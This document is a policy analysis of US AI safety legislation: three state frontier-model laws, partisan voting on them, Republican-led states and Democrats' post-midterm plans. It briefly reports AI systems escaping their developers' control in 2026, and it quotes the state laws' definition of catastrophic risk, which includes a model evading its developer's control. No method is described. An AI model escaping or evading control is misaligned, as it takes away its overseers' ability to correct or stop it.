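Public attention may have increased the pressure for stronger legislation. But there had also been alarming reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, and the administration had already used export controls to stop a release in June. After that, a legal power to block models was a smaller step than it would have been in 2025.

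Congress passed no AI safety law before the election, although House Democrats pushed for votes on AI safeguards. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called on lawmakers to "act urgently" (ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026)), and 107 of them asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold the votes (Stan (2026), in *Action, not vacation*). Members had introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found more lawmakers willing to regulate but no quick path to a law.

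The party-cue prediction was that Trump's order would divide the parties over whether states may regulate AI. The Senate hasn't voted on that question again, so there is no second roll call to compare with the earlier 99 to 1 vote. The other evidence is mixed. Progressive groups started to describe preemption as a Republican policy. Yet six months after the order, a Democrat helped write a preemption bill, which met resistance from her own party.

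### Three state laws on one model

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a template. Their main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

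The table compares the laws in their final form.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
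| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

After California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of researchers for advice on frontier models. Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrow bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, after the researchers had reported, he added requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. He also proposed outside audits, to begin in 2030, but dropped them in September. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto. SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe how they manage risks, whereas SB 1047 would have kept some dangerous models off the market.

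New York's bill was weakened more, and after the legislature had passed it. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for changes, and she signed the bill in December only after legislative leaders agreed to replace much of it with California's language. The final law dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fines by 90%, but kept New York's faster deadline for reporting incidents.

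Illinois legislators strengthened the template by adding the audits that Wiener had given up. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that they did so with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. TechNet, a trade group for the wider technology industry, objected that without national standards, auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

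Illinois Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from acting as an auditor, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Legislators responded by specifying who could conduct an audit and what it had to cover. They also delayed the main duties by a year and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. Curran joined a 13–0 committee vote for one of the amendments, as recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026).

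The laws in all three states also let a developer comply by following a federal rule that the state accepts as equivalent. In Illinois, the federal rule must require audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. If Congress passes a weaker standard without preempting state law, developers will still need an audit in Illinois.

### How the parties voted

The partisan gaps below compare yes votes among members who voted. For the state bills, the estimates combine vote totals with each party's seat count and assume that all the no votes came from Republicans. Ranges reflect uncertainty about which party the absent members belonged to and, in California, whether any Republicans voted yes. If some Democrats voted no, the true gap is smaller.

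| Measure | Chamber | Vote | Estimated partisan gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the federal ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | US Senate | 99–1 | 2 (exact) |
| SB 53, September 2025 | California Senate | 29–8 | 80 to 100 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | New York Senate | 58–1 | 5 to 6 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | New York Assembly | 119–22 | 47 to 58 |
| SB 315, May 2026 | Illinois Senate | 52–5 | 26 to 29 |
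| SB 315, May 2026 | Illinois House | 110–0 | 0 |
| Texas HB 149, spring 2025 | Texas House | 146–3 | 3 |
| Texas HB 149, spring 2025 | Texas Senate | 31–0 | 0 |

The votes don't suggest that Trump's December 2025 order led Republicans to oppose state AI laws. The largest partisan gap was in California, three months before the order. Five months after it, no Illinois House Republican voted against a law of the kind Trump had told his administration to challenge.

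Illinois Republicans may have gone along with the bill for other reasons. Two leading developers supported it, and much of it repeated duties they already faced elsewhere. Legislators had also amended it to meet Republican concerns. Republicans held about a third of the seats in each chamber, so they couldn't have stopped the bill, and they would have gained little by voting against something popular. Eight House members did not vote, which is a less visible way to object than voting no.

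New York's Senate and Assembly considered the same policy in the same month, when voters were paying equally little attention to both. Nearly every senator voted yes, but a large group of Assembly members voted no, so the difference must have come from something within the chambers, such as party leaders' advice or how sponsors presented the bill.

### Republican-led states

Texas's HB 149 had almost unanimous support, but it requires much less of developers. It prohibits companies from creating AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully, and it gives them a protected program for testing new products. Its Republican sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, first proposed a much stricter bill that would have required risk assessments for AI used in important decisions. The final law doesn't require a frontier-model framework or audit, so its passage is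 weak evidence about Republican support for AI safety policy.

Utah's HB 286 is a better test. Doug Fiefia's bill would have required frontier developers to publish plans for protecting the public and children. The White House told Utah legislators it categorically opposed the bill, which failed in early 2026.

Comparing Utah with Illinois suggests that a party cue matters most when it targets a particular bill and goes directly to the legislators who can kill it. Trump's staff did this in Utah with HB 286. In Illinois, Trump's general order didn't stop Republicans from supporting SB 315, and the White House had little reason to make the same effort there because Democrats could pass the bill alone. A count of Republican votes on successful bills would miss the influence in Utah because HB 286 did not pass.

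Fiefia's later victory in a state Senate primary suggests that Republican voters didn't punish him for the bill. But legislators had to decide in February and March, when they knew what the White House wanted and could only guess how voters would react.

### Whether attention came before the laws

AI rose as a policy priority in Navigator's polls during 2026, too late to have caused the AI safety laws in California and New York. In California, Wiener had been working on frontier-model rules since early 2024. New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and both governors had signed their states' laws by the end of that year.

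The origin of the Illinois bill is harder to date. Senators introduced SB 315 in January 2025, but in May 2026 they replaced its whole text with the AI safety bill, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Legislators had also been considering a separate bill with the same title, listed in Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), which included published frameworks and incident reports. The final vote on SB 315 came during the rise in public concern and a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, so either could have helped it pass. But the sponsors openly modeled the bill on the two earlier laws, and legislators may well have passed something similar without any new alarm.

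Incidents fit the federal timeline better than public attention does. Members of Congress began treating AI safety much more urgently in September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping control. An election was also less than two months away, so the effect of the incidents can't be separated from that of the campaign.

The changes to the state bills give Culpepper's argument some support. In 2025, when few voters were paying attention, California's bill lost its aud

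 requirement and New York's lost its ban on dangerous releases. In 2026, when more were, Illinois put audits back. Hochul's changes to the New York bill are an especially good example of quiet politics, because she and legislative leaders negotiated them in private after the legislature had voted overwhelmingly, and in public, for a stricter version.

Illinois doesn't clearly fit Culpepper's theory, which is about politicians overruling companies, because the companies there were divided. The two developers most affected supported the audits, perhaps because they already had outside evaluators, or because they preferred a familiar state law to an unpredictable federal one.

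Three laws are also too few to separate the effect of public attention from the effects of other changes. Between September 2025 and July 2026, AI models became more capable, companies gained experience with the California rules, and Trump's order gave Democratic states a reason to defy him. Any of these would be a reason to expect a stronger law in 2026. Even an irrelevant factor has a one in six chance of putting three laws in the right order, because there are only six possible orders.

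The three state laws aren't independent of each other, because New York's governor copied from California and Illinois copied from both. Democrats controlled the legislature and governorship in all three states, so the laws can't show whether public attention helps where Republicans are in charge. To find out, researchers would need to collect frontier-model bills from every state, including those that failed, and compare them with local news coverage or polls from before each vote.

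Laws can also produce public attention. Manhattan voters heard about AI policy in 2026 partly because a super PAC had targeted Alex Bores over the RAISE Act.

### What the winners have promised

Democrats drew different conclusions from the midterms about data centers and AI safety. Three days after the vote, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted in Claims Journal, described plans for bills on both. Chuck Schumer, who is likely to lead the Senate, listed data centers' effect on energy costs among his priorities. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, is planning a single large data center bill covering electricity costs, water use and secrecy.

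Most of the safety proposals come from other people. Trahan wants independent experts to evaluate leading models, and she wants a law making clear that companies are responsible when their AI systems cause harm. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police developers. Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, was more cautious and promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation." By December 4, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) was describing Democrats as seeing the speed of AI development as a reason to act.

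Hearings are relatively easy to hold because a committee majority can demand documents and testimony without the president's agreement. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), which advises companies, the law firm WilmerHale predicts questions about how developers test models before release and whether the government's renamed testing center is still independent.

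Passing a law will be much harder. WilmerHale counted 256 Democrats and 169 Republicans in the new House, and 55 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the Senate, with a few seats not yet included. On those numbers, Democrats need five Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate.

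Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI. On November 6, he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, but gave no details. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, still thought a law was more likely than most people expected, because a crisis could change enough votes or Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that has to pass every year. Republicans tried to attach preemption of state AI laws to such a bill in 2025 but failed because they needed Democratic votes, and Democrats will likewise need Republican votes.

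Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act a year ago, but Trahan writes that she now wants to build on it. Trahan also writes that California will soon certify the independent evaluators who work with frontier developers. The best-known AI promises from the newly elected governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia were about data centers.

### Whether the bills are still bipartisan

Several federal safety bills have had sponsors from both parties. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on safety and transparency requirements, in the summer of 2026. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing of advanced models by the Energy Department in 2025. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that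 members of Congress have also formed a bipartisan caucus.

All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Republicans will then have to decide whether to put their names on a bill that a Democratic majority controls. Moran seems willing to keep arguing for safety within his party. His essay for the news site Transformer, published in the same series as Trahan's, is titled *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*. The title combines the competitiveness and safety frames.

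The FRONTIER Act may be the first test, because Trahan is already making it stricter. Her revised version would give independent evaluators access inside the largest AI companies, make developers report near misses, and let the government order a company to fix or pause a model. She writes that the original requirements "once felt like the best we could hope for" under Republicans and are now "table stakes". A Republican who agreed to the summer's bill has not agreed to let the federal government pause models, and Democrats still need at least five Republican votes in the Senate.
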